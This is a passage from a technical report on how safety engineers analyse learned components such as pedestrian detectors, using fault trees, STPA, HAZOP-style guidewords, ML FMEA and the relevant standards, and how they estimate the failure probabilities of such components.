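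STPA also gives no probabilities. Mylius thinks expert judgement may be more appropriate where there are few data, as with frontier AI. But the engineer then has a long list of scenarios and no calculation to show which matter most. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes both fault trees and STPA among the tools for AI risk, and argues that analysts should build scenarios in a form that lets them estimate likelihoods.

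An engineer can find causes with STPA and then put them in a fault tree. For example, "operators are used to false alarms" can go under the override. The tree shows that this habit can defeat both safety systems, while a false reading from the pressure sensor leads to the top event only if the vision system also fails. The engineer can estimate how often operators override a correct warning and include that estimate in the calculation.

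Using both methods doesn't help much with the trained model, however. If the analyst asks why the controller treated the doorway as empty, one answer is that the model missed the passenger, which is already a leaf in the fault tree. The control structure shows where the model's output goes, but not which passengers the model will miss.

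## Can the failures of a learned component be listed in advance?

Suppose a car has a trained model that detects pedestrians and an emergency brake that acts on what it detects. Asked for the model's failure modes, one engineer might answer that it misses pedestrians. Another might say that it has trouble with dark clothes at dusk, and a third that it has learned to look for pavements instead of people. All three could be right about the same accident, but they are describing different things:

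- The wrong output is what the model gets wrong, such as reporting an empty road when someone is on it.
- The triggering condition is the circumstance in which this happens, such as dark clothes at dusk. Nothing has broken.
- The reason inside the model is whatever it learned in training that makes it respond this way, such as a reliance on pavements.

For an ordinary part, an engineer can usually work out how a wrong output, the conditions that trigger it and the reason for it are connected. A garden tap gives no water on a frosty morning because there is ice in the pipe, and anyone who understands taps could have predicted it. For a trained model, an engineer can list all the wrong outputs if the output has a simple, fixed form, but the triggering conditions are endless and engineers know few of the reasons.

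### Wrong outputs

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency brake of this kind for a simulated car and published the whole safety argument for its trained parts. The system, SMIRK, works like this:

1. A radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A trained model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
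4. If the result passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The main requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. SMIRK can violate this in only two ways. It can fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it can brake when no pedestrian is in the way, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe, but in that case the driver can still brake. With ghost braking, the driver has no chance to react.

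An engineer can do the same for other components by writing down the outputs a component can give, deciding which are safe in each situation, and counting all the rest as failures. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, take a similar approach when they define a misperception as any output other than the true one. The engineer then divides up the failures with yes-or-no questions, so that none can fall between two categories. For the pedestrian detector, the questions might be:

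- Is a pedestrian in the car's path?
  - If yes, does the model report one? If it doesn't, the pedestrian is **missed**.
    - If it does, is the report in time for the car to brake? If not, it is **late**.
      - If it is in time, is the position close enough to the true one? If not, it is **misplaced**.
  - If no, does the model report one anyway? If it does, the report is **false**.

The engineer can tell that these four kinds of wrong output are a complete list without knowing how the model works. Similarly, a thermometer can fail only by reading too high, too low or not at all, whatever is inside it. If several people are near the road, the engineer asks the questions about each of them and counts a report as false if it matches nobody.

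Each kind of failure leads to a requirement. SMIRK's model may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most one false report per thousand images. It must estimate a pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second.

SMIRK's model has more than one chance to detect each pedestrian, which makes a limit of 7% less alarming. Even at the top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels only about two metres between images, so a single miss adds little danger. Several misses in a row are more dangerous, so Borg and colleagues also require that in 99% of five-image sequences, the model misses a pedestrian in at most one image.

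Many errors are harmless, such as overlooking a distant car. Salay and colleagues identify the dangerous ones by pairing a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. When a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, for example, the dangerous errors are failing to detect an oncoming car and misjudging its position or speed.

They put any crashes that these pairs do not cover into a residual class. To estimate its size, they suggest using an American list of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and so leaves 0.6%. As they acknowledge, this assumes that data on human drivers' crashes apply to automated cars. The assumption looks weak for ghost braking, since people seldom make an emergency stop without a reason.

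### Triggering conditions

Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to think of ways a process could go wrong. A team combines each property of each part of a plant with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the flow in a pipe, "reverse" prompts the team to ask what could send the liquid backwards. SHARD's five guidewords for software messages, from "omission" to "value", work the same way.

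Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They used 52 properties to describe the path of light from its source to an object, then to the camera and the software. Combining these with 17 guidewords gave 884 pairs to consider. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and produced 947 entries. For example, "no" suggests a surface that reflects no light, "part of" suggests an object partly hidden behind another, and a guideword for regular repetition suggests a lamp that flickers 50 times a second.

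Many of these could be leaves under "the model misses a pedestrian", and each could lead to a requirement, such as testing the model under flickering street lamps. But the 947 entries are not a complete list. A combination can have any number of meanings, so the list depends on which ones the experts think of. Some conditions matter only together, as when dark clothes are hard to see only against a dark background, and the 947 entries form almost 448,000 pairs.

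The checklist also applies to computer vision in general, so it cannot show which people a particular model has trouble with. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of an obstacle detector on a train that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. An engineer would not suspect this from knowing how light and cameras work.

Systematic testing has the same gap. Borg and colleagues generated images of pedestrians in 4,928 simulated scenes, using 616 combinations of speed, direction and position for each of eight human figures. They chose the combinations to cover SMIRK's operating conditions systematically, but the eight figures were the ones their simulator offered, and none was a girl or a wheelchair user. Testing every possible image is impossible, because there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of even 640 by 480 pixels.

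A list of failures that is complete today might not stay complete. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that many safety-critical systems with trained models work in "open worlds", where they will meet new things, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, even in the conditions their designers intended.

A model's error rate can also rise without any new kinds of input. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the model makes more mistakes if the rare cases become more common. For example, a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital may make more mistakes at a veterans' hospital. This is one form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

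Engineers can shorten the list by restricting where the system operates. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK only for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. This removes rain, darkness and crowds from the list, but someone who has fallen may still be lying in the road. A tree for "the car hits a pedestrian" should therefore include that person, even though the model's requirements do not. The car also has to recognise when it is outside its intended conditions. The National Academies warn that if it uses a trained model to check for fog, that check will make mistakes too.

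Another option is to have the system reject anything unfamiliar, as SMIRK's second model does to prevent ghost braking for objects such as traffic cones. But the second model could also reject a correctly detected pedestrian in an unusual costume, and the car would then not brake.

The National Academies add that no such check is perfect. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so the check can miss a new object that differs in some other way. The check is also hard to test, because once engineers have examples of something new, they usually train the model on them. The study recommends a continuing process in which the system flags new things and engineers collect data on them and retrain the model. An engineer can write this requirement without knowing what the new things will be, but the retraining may come too late to protect the first pedestrian of an unfamiliar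 kind.

### Reasons inside the model

If engineers knew why a learned component fails, they could predict many triggering conditions at once. *Planning for Mistakes* describes image models that mistook dogs in snow for wolves and failed to recognise cows on a beach, because they relied on the background. If engineers knew that a pedestrian detector relied on pavements, they could expect it to miss people on grass, in snow and on station platforms before testing it there.

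Engineers can't read the reasons for a failure out of a network as they can out of a program. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examined the methods that ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, recommends for checking software. It found that if nobody can interpret how the software works, only about a quarter of the verification methods apply, but nearly all of the testing methods do. So it is much easier to discover that a model fails than why. In 2025, the National Academies still called for better tools to explain models' outputs. They also suggested changing an image's background to see whether the model's answer changes, but this tests only for a reason that somebody already suspects.

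Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, used guidewords to analyse an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and a trained model. They applied the guidewords to the robot as a whole, to the development of the model and to the model's internal structure. Some of the words needed new meanings. "Less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, here means too little data. They also added five words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that people cannot label).

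| Where they applied it | Deviation | Possible cause | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole robot | No action | The camera sends no data | Guide the robot by sound as well |
| Development | Wrong label | Someone makes a mistake while labelling images | Check the labels |
| Development | Attack on data collection | Someone has contaminated the data | Check where the data came from |
| Inside the model | Wrong extraction of features | Unsuitable kernel size (the size of the image patch that a layer examines at once) | Choose a size that suits the data |

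The rows on development give requirements that a tree of the robot's parts would probably lack. The last row is less helpful for finding reasons, because an unsuitable kernel size is a mistake in building the model, and correcting it would not reveal that the model has learned to rely on snow. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing guidewords is subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause.

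### When nobody can define the safe outputs

Listing every wrong output requires knowing which outputs are safe. For a pedestrian detector, this means knowing what counts as a pedestrian, including whether the word covers a child on a scooter or someone kneeling to change a tyre. It is hard to write a rule that settles all such cases, which is often why engineers used machine learning. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) points out that if engineers could write a specification, they might not need a trained model.

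Training data are a poor substitute for a specification. According to Salay and Czarnecki, a specification is valuable because it covers cases that nobody has tried, while a training set contains only its own examples and may not be representative. The National Academies likewise describe the data as a specification that is always incomplete. Safety then depends on assuming that the correct output for an input between two training examples lies between the outputs for those examples.

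The labels may not be consistent either. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched the first.

Even so, the four kinds of wrong output are exhaustive under any definition of a pedestrian. But an engineer who can't settle the borderline cases can't fully test whether the model meets its requirements.

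Defining safety by what the car does instead of what the detector reports can help. The requirement is then that the car must not hit anyone, whether or not they count as a pedestrian. This works less well for ghost braking, because somebody still has to decide which objects justify an emergency stop. Borg and colleagues assume that the car has a separate system for large animals, so they count it as ghost braking if SMIRK mistakes a deer for a pedestrian and brakes. In a car without that separate system, braking for the deer might be right.

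A partial definition can also be useful. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example that if pedestrians must be less than 9 feet tall, the software can reject reports of taller ones. SMIRK's rule against pedestrians in mid-air works the same way. These rules can remove false reports but can't find a missed pedestrian, because they only check what the model reports.

Some researchers use human sight as the standard instead. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a proposal that the model should recognise an object in an altered image if a human driver still can. This standard covers missed objects, but only for the kinds of change that somebody thought to test.

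A list of failures will be incomplete when the output has no fixed form. For a model that suggests replies to emails, *Planning for Mistakes* lists seven kinds of bad reply, among them rude ones, unintelligible ones and ones that take too long, and then adds "or wrong in other ways". This last item is needed because a reply could avoid all seven and still promise a customer a refund that the company does not offer. Dividing replies into harmful and harmless covers every case but would not help anyone write a requirement. The failures of a plan are also hard to list, because each step can be safe when the sequence is not. A household robot might put a towel on the hob while clearing the table and switch on the hob ten minutes later.

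Engineers can make the list of failures short again by restricting the model's output. If the email model can only choose from 20 replies that the staff have approved, it can fail by choosing the wrong reply, not replying when it should, or replying when it should not. However, it is much less useful than a model that can write its own replies.

### Accurate outputs that are dangerous

An output can be accurate and still contribute to an accident. Smith and colleagues use the term "hazard contribution modes" for the ways in which a trained component's output can lead to a hazard. They sort them by whether the output is accurate, and whether it is what engineers would expect from the requirements and from testing the model before use. This gives four modes, which they illustrate with these examples:

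| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car correctly measures its distance to a lane marking that is no longer valid, and follows it out of its lane | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts across it |
| Unexpected | An aircraft makes a turn that its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require the opposite turn | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

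The failure in the lane-marking example could happen during roadworks if the training data did not include temporary or removed markings. The model would correctly measure the distance to the wrong line.

In the aircraft example, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by trial and error, receiving a reward for successful manoeuvres. Banking left is often a good choice. But when two aircraft suddenly meet head-on, the rules require both to bank right. If the drone banks left and a human pilot follows the rules, both aircraft turn towards the same side and may collide.

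These modes differ from failure modes. Some component failures are harmless, and the two accurate modes can cause an accident even when nothing has failed in the usual sense, as in Leveson's chemical reactor.

These failures fit into a list that counts every unsafe output as a failure. If the model's task is to locate the edge of the lane that the car should be in, reporting the old marking puts that edge in the wrong place. If the drone's task is to choose a turn that keeps the two aircraft apart, banking left is the wrong output. So the engineer has to base the requirement on what the whole system needs, which for the drone requires knowing the rules of the air as well as the model.

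Smith and colleagues suggest different countermeasures for expected and unexpected outputs. Engineers can largely prevent the expected ones, for example by adding old lane markings to the training data. For the unexpected ones, they have to rely more on detecting dangerous outputs during operation and on safeguards elsewhere in the system. Unexpected outputs can become expected as engineers learn more. For example, once they have tested the car with pedestrians in dark clothes, a failure to detect one is no longer unexpected. Smith and colleagues do not claim that their modes are complete, and offer them as a guide to thinking about causes.

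### One leaf or many?

Kästner recommends treating a model's failure as a basic event, without breaking it down further, because engineers can speculate about why a model fails but can rarely identify the precise cause. They should assume that any prediction may be wrong and design the rest of the system to tolerate errors.

This position leads to requirements for safeguards that work without the model, such as the pressure sensor on the train doors. These safeguards work even if nobody has guessed the triggering condition. But the only requirement the single leaf gives for the model itself is a limit on how often it may fail.

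A leaf that reads only "the model fails" is also too coarse for the emergency brake, because fixing one kind of failure can make another worse. If engineers make the detector more sensitive, it will miss fewer pedestrians, but the car may brake for more shadows. Missed, late and misplaced reports belong in the tree for "the car hits a pedestrian", and false reports belong in the tree for "the car brakes for nothing". Kästner also separates missed people from false reports when he works forward from a model's mistakes to their consequences. The disagreement is about whether to add the triggering conditions too.

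Salay and colleagues divide the cases into classes by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or poor light, and put all remaining cases into one further class. To calculate the probability of a dangerous misperception, they multiply how common each class is by how often the model makes the error in it, then add the results. The National Academies also recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, each with its own data and accuracy target. Otherwise, training can improve average accuracy while reducing accuracy in rare situations.

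Breaking the failure down this way lets engineers write requirements that they could not derive from the single leaf. Borg and colleagues, for example, require images of pedestrians from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h, including some who are partly hidden. Engineers can also set a separate limit on misses for each condition, or forbid the system to operate in conditions where the model does badly.

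An incomplete fault tree is dangerous because it may look complete. Suppose an engineer puts an OR gate under "the model misses a pedestrian", with leaves for dark clothes, low sun and partly hidden people. According to this tree, preventing those three conditions guarantees that the model never misses anyone.

The engineer can avoid this by adding a leaf for "any other condition", as Salay and colleagues do with their remaining class. Nobody can prevent an event that nobody has identified, so with this leaf in the tree, no path set that relies on the model can be satisfied. The engineer has to find one that doesn't rely on the model, such as the path set for the train doors that relies on the pressure sensor and on preventing misuse of the override. The detailed tree therefore leads to the same safeguard as Kästner's single leaf, and also to requirements for the data and the tests.

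An engineer can set a limit on misses under "any other condition" and test whether the model meets it, but the test may not reveal a serious problem. If one person in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, missing every wheelchair user adds only 0.01 percentage points to the model's miss rate.

Kästner's tree for the train doors already lists one triggering condition, poor lighting, as its own leaf next to the one for the model. It is worth listing separately because the railway can install better lamps. This suggests that a condition should have its own leaf if someone can prevent it, detect it or test the model in it. The rest can stay under "any other condition".

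## How are learned components placed in fault trees in practice?

Engineers have published few attempts to place learned components in fault trees. In *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023) found 24 primary sources that applied fault trees or FMECA (FMEA with an added ranking of how critical each failure is) to systems with AI components. They compared the sources' context, scope and maturity. The systems came from many safety-critical fields, and the proposed methods needed more evidence that they worked. Even so, they expect both techniques to remain the main tools for analysing failures.

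### Failures and deficiencies

Most engineers would think to include a broken camera in a fault tree, but they could more easily forget a trained model that misreads a stop sign when the camera is working. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, calls this second kind of cause a functional insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the insufficiency can be in the specification or in the component's performance, and that it leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it.

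Marc Zeller of Siemens developed component fault and deficiency trees to cover both kinds of cause. These trees extend the component fault trees that Steiner and Liggesmeyer used for the cruise control system. A deficiency is an insufficiency combined with its triggering condition, and is a leaf in the tree. Each component's tree also shows the measures that guard against its failures and deficiencies.

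*Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), a US patent on the method, gives an example of a component with a trained model. In words, its tree is:

- The component passes on a wrong output (AND)
  - Something goes wrong inside the component (OR)
    - F: the hardware fails
    - D: the trained model has a deficiency
  - M: the robustness check, which runs while the system is in use, does not catch the problem

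The minimal cut sets are {F, M} and {D, M}. Suppose the hardware fails once in 100,000 uses, the deficiency appears once in 1,000, and the check catches 90% of problems. The component then passes on a wrong output about once in 10,000 uses, almost always because of the model's deficiency.

This calculation assumes that the check is equally good at catching both kinds of problem. A check that compares each image with the training images would probably flag the black picture from a dead camera, but it might miss a sharp picture of a stop sign that the model misclassifies. An engineer who suspects such a difference should give F and D separate checks in the tree.

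For the stop sign, the patent suggests adding similar images to the training data or fitting a second camera. More training data makes D less likely, while a second camera adds an event to the cut set. The second camera may not help much if the same model reads both images, because it could misread the sign in both. The patent calls this kind of weakness a common-cause deficiency, by analogy with common-cause failures.

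The main published trial is described in *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) and used a small toy vehicle that a person drives by remote control. A neural network detects objects and traffic signs in the camera image, other sensors measure the distance to nearby obstacles, and the software combines the two. If the vehicle is about to hit something, it brakes or slows down whatever the driver does.

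In the 2023 talk *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller applied the new trees to this vehicle. The two hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. The analysts gave every component its own tree, working back from the actuators to the sensors, and then used the cut sets to find where safeguards were missing. Different experts could work on different components, and later projects could reuse parts of the analysis.

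These trees add no new logic, since a deficiency behaves like any other basic event. Zeller and colleagues had already pointed out that an ordinary component fault tree can represent functional insufficiencies. Labeling deficiencies separately is useful mainly as a reminder. An analyst who has to fill in the deficiencies of every component is less likely to list only broken parts, and a program can check that each deficiency has a safeguard.

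Zeller says it is sometimes better to separate the insufficiency and the triggering condition than to combine them in one leaf. For example, a model might be bad at recognising dark clothes at dusk. Two leaves under an AND gate show that the engineer can either retrain the model or stop using the vehicle at dusk, and the second option is easy to overlook with a single leaf. An INHIBIT gate, which joins a cause to a condition, would also work.

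According to the patent, analysts can assign probabilities to deficiencies and then calculate the hazard's probability in the usual way. But Zeller listed this as an open problem in his talk, because no method existed for finding those probabilities. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong and Huang, 2021) proposes a way to estimate the reliability of a trained component and tries it on an underwater vehicle.

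### Parking without a driver

*Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* (Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, 2019) uses a fault tree to specify a system that parks cars in a garage. The driver gets out at the entrance, and the car and the garage's management system then find a space together. Pedestrians and ordinary cars use the same garage.

They started with nine safety goals and gave each a level from A to D, where D is the strictest. Preventing collisions with people is at level C, with other vehicles at level B and with objects at level A. Negating the goal about people gives the top event:

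- The car hits a person (OR)
  - Sense: the system gets the surroundings wrong (OR)
    - State: it misjudges an object's position, size or speed
    - Existence: it misses an object or reports one that is not there
    - Class: it mistakes one kind of object for another
  - Plan: the system chooses a harmful mission, route, behaviour, manoeuvre or trajectory
  - Act: the car steers, shifts gear, accelerates or brakes wrongly

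Some of the resulting requirements are very precise. For example, a car 2 metres wide in a space 2.3 metres wide has 15 centimetres to spare on each side. The system can misjudge the position of both the car and whatever is next to it, so each error can be at most 7.5 centimetres.

The required sensor range comes from the worst case, in which the automated car meets an ordinary car head-on and both are travelling at the garage's limit of 30 km/h. The automated car travels 4.2 metres before its brakes take effect, and the other car travels 14.2 metres because its driver takes longer to react. Each car then needs 4.3 metres to stop. With a safety margin of half a metre, the sensors need a range of at least 27.5 metres.

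This figure assumes a nearly dry floor. If the cars could brake only half as hard, the range would need to be about 36 metres. If the garage's rules require cars to reverse into spaces and drive out forwards, the range needed to the sides at the rear falls from 19 metres to about 5.

The requirements for recognising objects, a task engineers usually give to a trained model, are much vaguer. The rates of missed objects and false reports must suit the safety level, but Schönemann and colleagues do not give those rates. Classification must not lead to a "harmful situational interpretation". The system must also detect objects in all possible conditions in the garage, and no test could show that a model does this. That requirement comes from negating the leaf "any other condition".

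The tree led to exact numbers where they could be calculated from geometry and braking distances, but only to general aims where the answer depended on what a model had learned. The study still identified which wrong outputs need limits, and a later team could fill in the rates.

All the gates are OR gates, so every leaf is a cut set by itself and the only path set contains every leaf. The requirements may therefore be stricter than necessary. For example, if a ceiling sensor also watches the pedestrian, the car can miss that person without hitting them. The study requires the garage's sensors to detect objects hidden from the car, but it leaves the division of tasks between car and garage to future work. Once engineers have settled that division, they could put an AND gate under "the system misses a person" and allow each detector more mistakes.

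### From a safety goal to the training data

A requirement such as "detect people within 27.5 metres" still does not specify what data to collect for training the model. Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed the research on this step and describe two processes from the University of York that together link the system to the model. The first, SACE, starts with the whole system's operating conditions and passes safety requirements down to its components. The second, AMLAS, takes over when a component is a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

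The table below shows a possible route for the parking system. The first two rows follow the valet-parking study, and the other two illustrate how an engineer could continue.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car does not hit anyone. |
| Perception system | It detects people up to 27.5 metres ahead and locates them to within 7.5 centimetres. |
| Trained model | In the garage's lighting, it misses no more than a stated share of the people within that range. |
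| Training data | The images show people at every distance up to 27.5 metres, including children and people partly hidden by parked cars. The labels are accurate to well within 7.5 centimetres. |

Hawkins and colleagues sort data requirements into four kinds. In the garage, relevant data would come from indoor car parks, not motorways. Complete data would include someone crouching to pick up their keys. Accurate data would have correct labels, and balanced data would have enough children for the model to learn to recognise them as reliably as adults.

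It is hard to judge whether a dataset is complete enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework, by Barzamini and Rahimi, that provides a reference to compare the data with. It lists the concepts that matter in a field and their variations, then checks how many appear in the dataset. For pedestrians, the list might include wheelchairs, umbrellas and pushchairs. The comparison can reveal gaps, but only for variations on the list.

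The requirement on the model also needs a suitable measure. A common one is recall, the share of real cases that the model finds. If a model finds 990 of the 1,000 people in the test images, its recall is 99%, whether the ten it misses are at the far end of the garage or directly in front of the car. Shahbeigi and Hawkins therefore warn that high recall does not mean that a model is safe. They also cite a proposal to make such measures more cautious by accounting for the size of the test, how much of the domain it covers and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

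Another common requirement is robustness, which roughly means that the model keeps working when conditions change, though researchers have no agreed definition. A vision model may need to handle noisy or partly blocked images, and a language model may need to handle slang and typing mistakes. An engineer has to say which changes matter and where. For instance, missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty motorway than on a busy one.

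Engineers need to trace each requirement back to the one above it. This becomes harder when they retrain the model, because the new version may behave differently even though its requirements are the same. Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest writing a "satisfaction argument" for each link to explain why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one.

In a fault tree, the gates provide much of that argument. The AND gate shows why a miss by the model does not trap anyone if the pressure sensor on the train doors works. No gate connects the training data to the model's performance. Including more children in the data should reduce how many the model misses, but engineers cannot deduce by how much. Below the model's leaf, they have to rely on experiments, and neither York process gives detailed guidance on how to write the requirements there.

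### Errors in the training process

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, look for causes of failure in the way engineers build the model. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They adapt process FMEA, which car makers use to find out what could go wrong at each stage of manufacturing, and apply it to eleven steps of machine learning, from requesting data to analysing how the finished model performs in use.

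For each step, a template lists possible failures, their causes and good practices that could prevent them. Here are four examples:

| Step | What could go wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | The data arrive late and show the wrong season | Specify the season, place and weather |
| Collect data | The data leave out rare situations | Sample a wide range of situations |
| Deploy the model | The model keeps learning in use and picks up something wrong | Do not let it learn in use |
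| Validate the model | The test data are derived from the training data | Collect a separate test set |

The team scores each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, multiplies the three scores, and deals with the highest results first. For example, if data from the wrong season score 8, 5 and 6, the result is 240. The product can be misleading, because a failure that may kill someone, with scores of 10, 2 and 2, gets 40 and ranks below a failure with three scores of 4, which gets 64. Teams should therefore also look at severity separately.

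Some of the suggested countermeasures do not fit their failures well. For example, the template's countermeasure for poorly chosen features (the properties of the data that the model learns from) is to document how the data were transformed. This may help someone find the mistake later, but it does not improve the features. Schmitt and colleagues expect teams to adapt the template. They had not yet demonstrated the method on a real model and left this to a later publication.

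These causes would be awkward to put in a fault tree because they make misses more likely but don't by themselves cause a particular miss. A model trained only on summer images, for example, may still recognise most people in winter. An engineer can therefore use the FMEA to write requirements for the training process and keep the miss as the leaf, with a limit on its rate.

### What the standards ask for

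Engineers who build these systems have several standards to follow, and most of those standards leave the choice of analysis method to them.

| Document | Subject | Use of trees |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Suggests fault trees, among other methods |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from functional insufficiencies in vehicles | Permits them, but failure analysis alone is not enough |
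| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Requires a safety analysis without prescribing a technique |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety in any industry | Lists process FMEA among its methods, as guidance |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Safety cases for autonomous products | Permits a tree as evidence |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Gives attack trees as one way to find attack paths |
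| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft, 2025) | Machine learning in aircraft | Sets a development process; the separate guideline ARP4761 describes fault trees for aircraft systems |

The strongest reason to doubt fault trees comes from the history of ISO 21448. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the committee revising ISO 26262 saw the need for this standard between 2016 and 2018, because an approach based on component failures needed a complement for systems whose limitations could cause accidents without any failure.

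ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. Engineers try to make the known dangerous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. A fault tree is useful for the first task because an analyst can give a known condition its own leaf. Finding unknown scenarios requires other methods, such as driving and testing.

Researchers have adapted fault trees to this standard. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes two proposals that combine fault trees with event trees, and one that uses STPA to derive requirements for trained perception components. The German car industry's association also treats the methods as complementary, and its December 2025 guide has separate entries for fault trees, STPA and the analysis of intended functionality (VDA, 2025).

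The newer documents on AI cover what engineers must show in more detail than how to find it out. UL 4600, for example, calls for acceptable training data and for functions that tolerate variation in the data. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out four phases, including safety analysis, but *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) notes that it does not specify the safety requirements the AI must meet. Schmitt and colleagues found that ISO 21448, UL 4600, TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 all mention the safety of machine learning without prescribing specific techniques for the whole process of building a model.

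Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers find the paths an attacker could take, then rate how feasible each one is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. These ratings resemble the costs and skills on the leaves of an attack tree more than the probabilities in a fault tree.

Two of the documents are due to change or be replaced. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance and has no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko Digital, part of a certification company. The international bodies ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification to follow it, TS 22440, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples. They closed the comment period on a draft of the third part in April 2026.

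EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing ED-324 with its American counterpart, SAE. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The two bodies' August 2025 presentation to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By June 2027, EUROCAE plans to add supporting information and a gap analysis for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

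Zeller and Schnitzer say that the main rail safety standard, EN 50126, does not yet cover the development of trained models. The German project safe.trAIn therefore had to build its own safety argument for a driverless regional train that uses a trained model to detect obstacles. The project ran from 2022 to 2024 with 16 partners and a budget of €23 million.

The team started from a list of known problems with AI, such as wrong labels and overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. For each problem, they tried to set a checkable requirement and produce evidence that the model met it. They often needed expert judgement to set the thresholds, because nobody could work out exactly how a given problem would affect the train's safety.

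They found suitable methods for many of the problems, including wrong labels and overfitting. But they could not show that they had dealt with the differences between synthetic and real images, or with the model's unreliability in rare situations. To deal with rare situations, they would have needed a way to identify them in advance and a dependable way to detect, while the train was running, anything outside the model's training.

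## What probability can be given to a model's failure?

The fault tree for the train doors gives the model an invented failure probability of 0.001. A real railway would have to estimate this probability. The model's failure rate in service can be very different from its error rate on test images, which is the most obvious source for an estimate. Even if the model misses only one person in 1,000 on the test images, 0.001 may therefore be the wrong number for the leaf.

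### Why test accuracy is the wrong number

Like ordinary software, a trained model that has stopped learning makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines its failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

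The probabilities P(x) are the operational profile, so the model's failure probability depends on where it operates. Suppose the model misses 1 in 2,000 adults and 1 in 50 small children.

| Where | Small children among the people in the doorway | People missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| Commuter station | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| Station beside a primary school | 20% | 4.4 |

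The tree allowed the model to miss about 2.4 people in 1,000. The model stays within that limit at the commuter station but exceeds it beside the school, although its test accuracy is the same in both places. If a school opens next to the commuter station, the failure rate there will rise even though the model hasn't changed, and it will exceed the limit once small children make up about one in ten of the people there.

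This is a distribution shift in which rare cases become common. The National Academies list two other causes: the training data may leave out some conditions in which the system operates, or may come from a simulation that differs from the real world.

Test sets can also differ from real use on purpose. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail. To find faults, engineers choose difficult cases. If half the people in the door tests were small children, the model would miss about 10 in 1,000, far more than at either station. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the cases to match real use, but only if they know the operational profile.

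Counting the faults doesn't help estimate the probability of failure either. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### How many trials without a miss?

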